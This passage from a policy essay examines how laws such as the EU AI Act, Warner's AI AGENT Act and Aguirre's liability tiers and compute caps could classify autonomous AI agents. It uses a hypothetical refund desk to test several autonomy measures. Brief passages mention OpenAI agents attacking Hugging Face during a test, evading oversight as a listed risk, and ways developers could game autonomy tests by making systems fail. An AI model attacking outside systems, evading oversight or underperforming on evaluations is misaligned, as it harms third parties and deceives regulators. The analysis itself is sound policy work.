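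The reply is also weaker for accidental agents than for commercial ones, because it depends on documents. A company that sells an agent has a website, a manual and a sales team, while the retailer has an engineer's note about a scheduling program and perhaps a purchase order for the classifier. A system that grew by small additions may have no document that describes the whole, and any that exists probably predates the latest addition.

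Even a perfect description of the intended purpose might not help, because it mainly records the goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user hands to the agent. For the refund desk, the danger lies in the means, such as trying another account on file after a card payment fails. Suppliers also could not have described in their manuals the risks that, according to Reed and colleagues, arise only when technologies from different suppliers interact and may not appear until the system is in use.

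The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission had scheduled the final version for the end of the year, but the law firm Slaughter and May found no formal timeline, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. The Commission's page still lists the text as a draft, so the rule about broad marketing could change.

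### Where the Act already counts autonomy

One part of the Act makes autonomy relevant whatever anyone intended. Under Article 51(1)(b), the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and point (e) includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission says such factors can be decisive.

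This shows that legislators can write autonomy into a statute, but the provision would not cover the refund desk. It applies to models, and the desk's autonomy comes from the scheduler and payment interface around its model. The duties would also fall on the model's provider, who may not know that the retailer exists. A modest model running unattended in a loop might not be designated, while a far more capable one could be, even if most customers only chat with it. That is sensible if the aim is to find models that could do large-scale damage, but designation would do little to help a regulator identify businesses that have stopped checking their software's decisions.

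Faroldi objects to these rules too, because the Act defines systemic risk partly through "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" and so still requires the provider to predict harm. The accompanying Code of Practice lists agentic sources of risk, such as long-term planning and evading oversight. But in Faroldi's view its remedies, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, suit systems that answer a prompt and stop. They can miss harm that builds up over a series of individually innocuous actions.

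### An American bill based on the user's permission

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), regulates the "custodial user agent", a software-based agent that is "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large online platform on that user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The draft does not specify what makes software an "agent" or set a level of autonomy.

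The test therefore depends on the user's permission, not on the developer's intent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which analysed the bill as introduced, also describes agents that users designate. The bill's main purpose is competition. It would require large platforms to let people use an agent of their choice to shop or manage an account for them. It was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

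A rule of this kind can cover some accidental agents. Suppose a shopper authorises a price-checking program to log in to a marketplace, and the program's maker later adds a loop that lets it place orders. If the program counts as a "software-based agent" at all, the rule covered it from the first login, and its growing autonomy doesn't change that. The draft's duties also concern the agent's conduct. The agent may not cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or go against the user's directions, it must keep real-time records, and it may not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's express consent.

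Software that nobody authorised falls outside the definition. The refund desk falls outside because it works for the retailer and its customers did not appoint it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would also have fallen outside, since they were running in a company's internal test and no platform user had sent them. Warner cited that attack when presenting the bill as part of a wider package, and Davis Wright Tremaine points to the bill's security and record-keeping duties as relevant, but those duties would apply to registered shopping assistants. Another bill in the package, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the attack because it would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment.

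Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

### The precedent of driving automation

Car regulators have dealt with a classification based on intent for longer. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the standard J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4, the system can, within limits, bring the car to safety without a driver's help. At level 5, it can drive wherever a person could.

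Under the 2021 edition of the standard, the manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and nobody measures it. This makes sense because a level 2 car and a level 4 car might drive the same route across town without a mistake, and an observer could not tell them apart from their driving. They differ in who is supposed to notice when something goes wrong. The manufacturer's intent settles that before the journey starts, which helps the driver and anyone who later has to assign blame.

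The drawback became clear in California, where the rules on testing autonomous vehicles used the SAE levels and applied only from level 3 up. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla said that its feature for automated driving on city streets was level 2 and would remain so on final release. The department accepted this, so Tesla's customers could use the feature on public roads without the permits and reports that the testing rules required. Bryant Walker Smith objected that the name "Full Self-Driving" revealed a higher ambition, but he was still arguing about which of Tesla's intentions should count.

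In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering. It cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and outside experts' opinions. Most of these concerned how the cars behaved on the road, but the case it brought that July was about advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. In February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, the department dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. By then Tesla had renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

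The advertising case against Tesla did not change how its cars were classified. The case depended on that classification, because the names were misleading only if the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla had to change its wording but could keep the cars' automation level. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, however, a European provider that advertises a system too broadly may change the system's legal class.

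### Which rules miss accidental agency

One way to test how much each of these rules depends on the builder's intent is to remove the reference to intent and see which additional systems the rule would cover. If Article 3(1) covered systems that "operate" with varying levels of autonomy, rather than those "designed to", its scope would hardly change. The definition requires so little that it already covers almost every agent, including systems that became agents by accident.

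Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. If it said "used" instead, it would also cover the refund desk system that starts managing clerks. The word "intended" therefore excludes some systems whose behaviour departs from their declared use without any person making the change. An ordinary refund desk system would be outside Annex III under either wording, because refunds are not on the list. The accidental agent in the personnel department is already covered, because its work is on the list. Rules based on declared purpose cover accidental agents whenever the work itself is listed, whether or not anyone meant to build an agent.

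The SAE levels are the clearest example of a rule that misses autonomy the builder did not intend. A level 2 car that turned out to need no supervision would stay at level 2 until its maker reclassified it. The United Kingdom's self-driving test also misses unintended autonomy. If these rules ignored intent, they would have to depend on how the car performs and whether anyone is watching the road, and drivers would no longer know for certain what their role is.

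The claim that rules based on the builder's intent fail to cover accidental agents is largely right for cars and only partly right for the EU AI Act. Removing intent from the Act's high-risk rules would not make them depend on autonomy. To cover the refund desk, legislators would have to add refunds to Annex III or make unsupervised action itself a trigger. Adding refunds would cover refund systems whether a clerk checks every step or nobody does, while a trigger based on unsupervised action would require a way to tell supervised systems from unsupervised ones.

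## How can a system's autonomy be measured?

Researchers have tried to estimate how much a system does unsupervised by examining the user's role, the software's code, records of use, the length of the tasks the system can complete, and the numbers inside the model. These methods give different results for the refund desk, partly because some of them measure something other than autonomy.

### The user's role

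Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels according to what the user still has to do. They illustrate every level with the same example, an agent with a fixed model and tools that is asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

1. The user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research. The agent helps when asked, perhaps by summarising a report.
2. The user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
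3. The user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, such as which studies to read more closely. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. The user is an *approver*. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off for a consequential action.
5. The user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise intervene.

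The refund desk fits level 5 closely. According to Feng and colleagues, a level 5 agent that meets an obstacle keeps trying solutions until one works, as the desk does when a card has expired. If a clerk had to approve every payment, the desk would drop to level 4.

The difference between these two levels may matter less than it seems. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a person's approval to do so. A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, but the risks are similar if the user can easily give that approval.

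In this scheme, the "user" can also be another AI system. If the retailer replaced the clerk with a second language model, the desk would arguably still be at level 4, even though no person would see any payment. A law that used these levels would have to require a human user.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets some tasks and a pass mark, and the agent first tries the tasks alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its proposals, then gives advice if it fails again, and so on with increasing help until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. An evaluator who starts with no help needs five rounds to place an agent at level 1, so they suggest starting from a guess at the agent's level.

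This procedure would rate an incompetent agent as less autonomous than a competent one, even if their owners left both unattended. Suppose the desk must settle 95% of refunds correctly to pass, and it settles 85% correctly by itself. The evaluator would add a helper and assign a lower level, although the desk has no helper in actual use and gets 15% of its cases wrong.

Feng and colleagues would use the levels in *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and, if the results supported the argument, issue a digital certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Other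 developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, though renewal might be faster for minor changes. This would address gradual increases in autonomy well, because connecting the loyalty-points system would force the retailer to have its refund desk tested again. But a retailer that doesn't know it has built an agent won't apply for the first certificate.

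Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead adapt the levels of driving automation, so their scale measures how much of the work a system can do without its owner. At level 1 it can do one task, at level 3 it does most tasks but needs human input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight or control. The desk would be at level 4 if staff stepped in when something unusual happened, and at level 5 if they did not.

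Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's power to change its surroundings separately from its autonomy. This rating combines the size of the system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the system affects the world only through people. An AI refund desk fits none of these categories well, because it moves real money without going through a person or touching a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their ratings need refinement, perhaps by adding the speed and reversibility of actions.

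### The code

An inspector can also read a system's orchestration code to see how much freedom its developers gave it, an approach Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. This is cheaper than watching an agent work, and it cannot trigger a harmful action because the inspector never runs the agent.

Cihon and colleagues score five attributes of an AI system as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. Two concern the system's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer orchestrates the agents' interactions, whether the agents consult a human, and how well people can see what is happening.

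Much of the scoring involves finding particular settings. In AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another can limit the number of rounds in a conversation between agents, and a system with no limit gets the highest score for orchestration. An agent that can run any code scores higher for actions than one with a few fixed tools.

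In the pilot, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for running without human input. Most applications kept the framework's default settings, although one, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines an agent's code to a protected container. A framework's makers may therefore have more influence over autonomy than the many developers who use it.

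The researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The overall figure was 0.64, which they call substantial, but it ranged from 0.67 for orchestration to 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The result for actions is the most worrying because a system's actions largely determine what harm it can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or a second framework, which makes the code harder to assess. All these figures are rough because they come from only ten applications.

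A system's settings can also be a misleading measure of its autonomy. An AutoGen agent set to consult a human after every step may continue without a human response after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. In other applications, one agent talks to the user while running many others that never do.

The refund desk would be hard to score. It would get a middle score for actions because its payment interface does one fixed job, and the highest score for human involvement because it has no approval step. For orchestration, its parts run in a fixed order, which suggests the lowest score, but its scheduler can retry an unsolvable case forever, which suggests the highest. An inspector who read only the code would also miss how the store of past cases changes the desk's plans over time.

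### Records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how agents behave when customers use them. One source was a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (a model's requests to run a program, such as a web search) made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other firms' software use Claude. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine each call in isolation. The other source was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions.

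Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from the moment Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company infers that better models don't fully explain the rise. Users may also have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs. These extreme turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and the new users used the agent differently.

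Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same unsupervised work sooner, as does an agent that divides the job among several copies of itself. Anthropic sells a version of one model that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes with no more supervision than before. The refund desk's runs might each take a few seconds, even if nobody had looked at its payments for a year.

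Approvals give more direct evidence that autonomy gradually increases as people get used to a system. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also says they may have been doing harder work, which needs more human input. Either way, a regulator who counted only approvals would probably overestimate how much supervision had declined.

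Anthropic had Claude rate each tool call in the API sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judge whether a person was involved. 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the results may not hold for shops or hospitals.

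Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. It sees each request and the text sent with it, but little of the customer's software that sends the requests. In the refund desk example, a model provider would receive a series of complaints and send back a series of plans. It might not know that the fifth plan follows four failed payments for the same customer, or whether a clerk reads the plans.

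The desk might not appear in the sample, because its language model may never make a tool call. The model only writes a plan, which the scheduler passes to the payment interface. If the desk did appear, it would probably score fairly high, because agents that triage customer-service requests scored above 6 for autonomy. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but all of them were in Claude Code, so it leaves out systems like the desk.

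### The length of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of AI agents, METR's *time horizon*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If a task has no reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate. It then runs an agent six times on each task, checks the results for cheating and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human.

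The curve's two parameters are the 50% horizon, *h*, and β, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimated chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). From this, METR (2026) derives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is 10 × 1/4, or 2.5 hours. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is 10 × 1/16, or about 38 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly on work that requires a high success rate.

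Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated that of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

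METR states that the horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also tests every agent without human help, regardless of how much its customers would supervise it, so a model with a horizon of a week might only ever be used in a chat window.

Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, if a clerk needs five minutes to settle a refund, an AI refund system is doing a five-minute task, even if it settles thousands of them and runs unsupervised for a long time. Adding a scheduler to the system does not change its time horizon.

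A horizon indicates how much autonomy a system could use if its owner allowed it, though mostly on tidy tasks that a computer can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

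### Inside the model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes looking for agency inside the language model and divides it into three properties. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from task to task. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for guidance. *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail. Independent operation is close to autonomy, while the other two have more to do with agency.

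As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To build one for persistence, researchers would collect examples in which a system keeps going and others in which it gives up, then adjust the weights until the total is high for the first kind and low for the second. The total then serves as a persistence score.

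The weights also define a direction, *v*, and moving the numbers in that direction raises the score. To change the model's behaviour, the operator adds a multiple of *v* to *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. A positive α should make the system more persistent and a negative α less so.

A real list has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). The score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If α is −1, *h* becomes (1.4, 0.2) and the score falls to 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.

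Boddy and Joseph would use one probe to read the score and another to supply the direction. A controller would then adjust α until the score reaches a chosen target. They call these controls "agency sliders". For example, an agent running critical infrastructure might have high persistence for reliability, but low independence.

The idea builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who trained similar probes to read and alter a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class. But Boddy and Joseph report no test of their own proposal and say it still needs empirical validation. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies persistence in the training examples, such as a confident tone. Researchers would have to check that moving the slider changes what an agent does over many steps, not only how it writes.

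Even a perfect probe would miss much of what makes the refund desk an agent. If an operator turned the language model's persistence down to the minimum, the scheduler would still send each unfinished case back to it. Turning down its independence might make the model suggest asking a clerk, but no clerk works at the desk.

### Scoring the refund desk

The table shows how the refund desk might score under each method, and what would change if a clerk approved every payment. The entries are judgements based on the published descriptions of the methods, since nobody has scored such a system.

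| Method | The desk as it runs now | With a clerk approving every payment |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | High for human involvement, middle for actions, unclear for orchestration | Low or middle for human involvement, otherwise the same |
| Observed use (Anthropic) | Probably above 6 out of 10, if it appears in the data | Possibly the same, because the provider may not see the clerk |
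| Time horizon (METR) | The horizon of its language model | The same |
| Internal probes (Boddy and Joseph) | No score yet | Probably little change, because the model is the same |

Adding a clerk clearly reduces the desk's autonomy, but only the code inspection and the levels based on the user's role would reliably detect the change. The time horizon and the probes mainly measure the language model, which the clerk doesn't alter. Anthropic's ratings are meant to measure autonomy, but they depend on what a provider can infer remotely.

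None of the five methods would detect smaller changes. When the manager raises the limit for refunds without approval from £20 to £200, the desk still sometimes asks for approval, so its level and code score would probably stay the same. Cihon and colleagues raise a similar problem by asking whether an agent that needs approval after several failed searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

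The retailer's payment records could provide a finer measure. Suppose the desk pays 1,000 refunds in a month, 800 of them for £15 and 200 for £100. With a limit of £20, it pays 80% of refunds without approval, but these account for £12,000 of the £32,000 paid out, or 37.5%. With a limit of £200, both figures are 100%. These percentages can be calculated without access to the language model and without deciding whether the desk is an agent. The method works because every consequential action passes through one payment interface, which would not be true of an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords.

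### From a measure to a legal test

A statute may need a better measure of autonomy than research does. Different inspectors would have to get the same result, or the same refund desk might have legal duties in one city and none in another. The agreement of 0.30 on actions in the code inspection pilot is too low for this. Anthropic says its 1-to-10 scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one score, so they are unsuitable for a fixed threshold.

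METR's figures come from a more careful procedure but are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasters, who care about the trend, but a legal threshold would depend on the horizon itself.

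The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A legal threshold of ten minutes might therefore separate models that hardly differ in ability.

A legal measure must also be hard to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar tasks. It notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes would noticeably change the result. A developer trying to avoid legal duties would want a lower score, which is easier to arrange because making a system fail a test takes little skill.

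Each of the other methods has a loophole. The retailer could put a second language model in the approver's role, or use a setting that asks for a person's approval but carries on if none arrives. If the law counted uninterrupted running time, the engineer could make the scheduler pause every minute. A developer might train its model to produce low probe scores without making it less persistent. Payment records are harder to manipulate because the retailer needs accurate ones anyway, though it could tell a clerk to click "approve" a thousand times a day.

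A threshold tied to harm is the hardest requirement to meet. In Anthropic's data, agents that send meeting reminders average 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieve patients' medical records average 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule that applied from an autonomy score of 7 would cover the reminder agents and exempt the medical records agents. Any legal limit based on autonomy alone would have the same defect.

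A regulator could avoid this by counting only consequential actions that no person approved. For the refund desk, it could define a consequential action as a payment above a threshold based on the retailer's past losses from mistaken refunds. The regulator would have no such record of losses for an agent whose worst mistake has not happened yet.

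## Should the law cap systems that are both autonomous and general?

A limit on autonomy alone would burden many harmless systems, such as agents that send meeting reminders. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes reserving the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to capability. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

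The reasoning is that people can usually manage a system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but can only bid. AlphaGo is superhuman, but only at the board game Go. A small language model can discuss any topic, but not very well, and it responds only when prompted. A system with all three properties could replace people in most jobs, and its supervisors might not understand it well enough to correct it. Aguirre calls such a system AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence but also matches the initials of the three properties.

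### Strict liability and how to avoid it

Aguirre would start with liability, because regulators take years to set up. Building or running a system with all three properties would count as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers activities like transporting explosives. Liability would be *strict*, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. It would also be *joint and several*, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any firm that contributed to the harmful system, and the firms would split the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could halt a dangerous project before it hurt anyone.

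A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, through one of five *safe harbours*:

- The system is *weak*, meaning roughly that it performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- It is *narrow*, with a fixed and limited set of tasks that it was specifically designed and trained for.
- It is *passive*, meaning that even after modest modification it could do very little without direct human control.
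- It is small, using at most a tenth of the computation that the caps described below would allow.
- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

For most of these, the developer would submit a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that an agency or accredited auditor must approve. For the small-system exemption, the developer would need only credible estimates of the computation.

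The aim is to make companies give up at least one of the three properties. Aguirre expects that most would not build AGI until they could show it was controllable, since their leaders would be at risk. But liability mostly works after the damage is done, and Aguirre accepts that it is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm. The longer-term plan is therefore a five-tier licensing system.

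| Risk tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a permanent kill switch |
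| RT-4 | Also above either computation cap | Banned unless an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

On paper, then, a company could still get permission to build AGI. The only absolute limit is the one on computation.

### Four systems in the tiers

Aguirre's definitions of "strong" mostly describe what a system can do. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without significant oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and readily learns new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

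The table applies these definitions to four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Strong | Not strong | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| Weak personal assistant | Strong | Strong | Not strong | RT-2 |
| Highly capable question-answering system | Disputable | Strong | Strong | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Refund desk | Strong | Depends on what the inspector examines | Depends on what the inspector examines | RT-1 to RT-3 |

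The car moves up a tier when it becomes a better driver. This looks odd but may not matter much in practice, because Aguirre would leave cars under existing vehicle regulation and exempt them from the stricter liability.

The assistant is weak, so it would also escape strict liability. But RT-2 would still require its maker to get a safety case approved in every country where people could use it, which is a heavy requirement for a program that books restaurants and sometimes makes mistakes.

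The question-answering system is harder to classify. Aguirre lists GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but the definition also covers systems that someone could easily make autonomous. The retailer's engineer did this with a short scheduling program. If that counts as easy, most capable chat models belong in RT-3. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent, and suggests training models to plan only a short way ahead or to avoid questions about what to do.

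The refund desk's classification depends on whether the inspector assesses the whole system or the language model inside it. As a whole, the desk is strong in autonomy, and perhaps in intelligence if it settles complaints as well as an experienced clerk, but not in generality, because it only handles refunds. The model inside it might also be able to draft contracts and write software at an expert level. An inspector who classified the desk by its model could therefore put it in RT-3 and require a shoe shop to prove that its refund software shares human values. It would be more sensible to classify the desk by what it can do with the tools it has, and to apply the rules on training only to the company that trained the model.

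### Where intent comes back

The safe harbours for weak and narrow systems depend partly on the developer's intentions. Suppose a company sells a model as a homework helper, but the model can also find software flaws as well as a specialist can. If it teaches less well than an expert teacher, it counts as "weak" at its intended task, and the company would be exempt from strict liability even for a break-in that used the model's unadvertised ability to find flaws.

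The exemption for passive systems avoids this problem because it depends on what the system could do after modest modification, not on what the developer intended. The other two exemptions could use the same approach.

The law could define a narrow system as one that performs only a fixed and limited set of tasks, even after modest modification. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would qualify because no small change would enable it to write emails. The refund desk probably wouldn't, because an engineer could get its language model to discuss almost anything by deleting a few lines of instructions. A retailer that wanted the exemption would have to buy a model trained only for refunds, unless the regulator decided that rewriting instructions was more than a modest change.

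The safe harbour needs a more careful definition of "weak", and Aguirre's own tiers contain one. They classify a system by the tasks it does best, and a general system by its performance across a broad range. Requiring a weak system to be below expert level at every task would exclude even a pocket calculator, which beats experts at arithmetic. Using the tiers' definition, and adding the words "even after modest modification", would remove the safe harbour's reference to intent. The homework helper would then probably lose its exemption if it also performed at an expert level in several other fields.

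Judging a system by what it does best, rather than by its intended tasks, requires more testing. An inspector with a list of intended tasks knows where to start, but what a system does best could be anything. The regulator would also have to define "modest", perhaps by setting a budget such as one week's work by a competent engineer. That would still be easier to check than a developer's intentions.

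### Capping computation

Because people will disagree about whether a given system is AGI, Aguirre adds a limit that does not depend on the answer. No AI output could take more than 10^27 operations (elementary calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) in total, counting both training and use. A second cap would limit running speed to 10^20 operations per second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, this is about the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres in early 2025. At that speed, 10^27 operations would take about 116 days.

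The first cap was higher than the computation used to train any system by March 2025. It was mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while the tiers and liability rules dealt with AGI. Controls built into the chips could help enforce both caps.

Aguirre's way of counting is unusually broad. It includes every computation whose result could have changed the output, such as preparing the data and training any other model that helped to produce it. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10^26 operations, uses it to write training material for a smaller one, and trains the smaller one with 3 × 10^26. The usual method would count only the 3 × 10^26 operations towards the smaller model's total, while Aguirre's would count at least 1.1 × 10^27, which is over the cap.

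The same method has an advantage over rules that assess each agent separately, because it would count computation across agents that use one another's work. When the OpenAI agents shared files on their message board in July 2026, the computation behind each file would have counted towards the output of any agent that relied on it. But the method leaves out trial models that people have judged and discarded, so a company could run many experiments to find a more efficient way to train, then count only the computation for the final model.

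Aguirre calls computation a "somewhat blunt tool" because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Computation also becomes a less reliable proxy as algorithms improve. The essay cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10^27 operations in March 2025 would need 10^26 by about September 2027. The international agency in Aguirre's plan could lower the cap to compensate if its members agreed.

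### Frontier models below 10^26

Evidence that the cap had lost much of its value came sooner. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which has made training computation a poor guide to what a model can do.

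The figure is a problem for the 10^27 cap and a bigger problem for the safe harbour for small systems, which extends up to 10^26. On the usual count, Anthropic could have claimed that exemption for most of its 2026 models by supplying estimates and keeping the models' running speed below a tenth of the second cap. Some of the world's most capable models would have faced only ordinary liability, however autonomous and general they were.

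The conclusion is less certain on Aguirre's broader count. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Aguirre would also add the training of any other model that supplied data, which could push some of the Claude models above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the same post that "most" also means the largest models may have used more.

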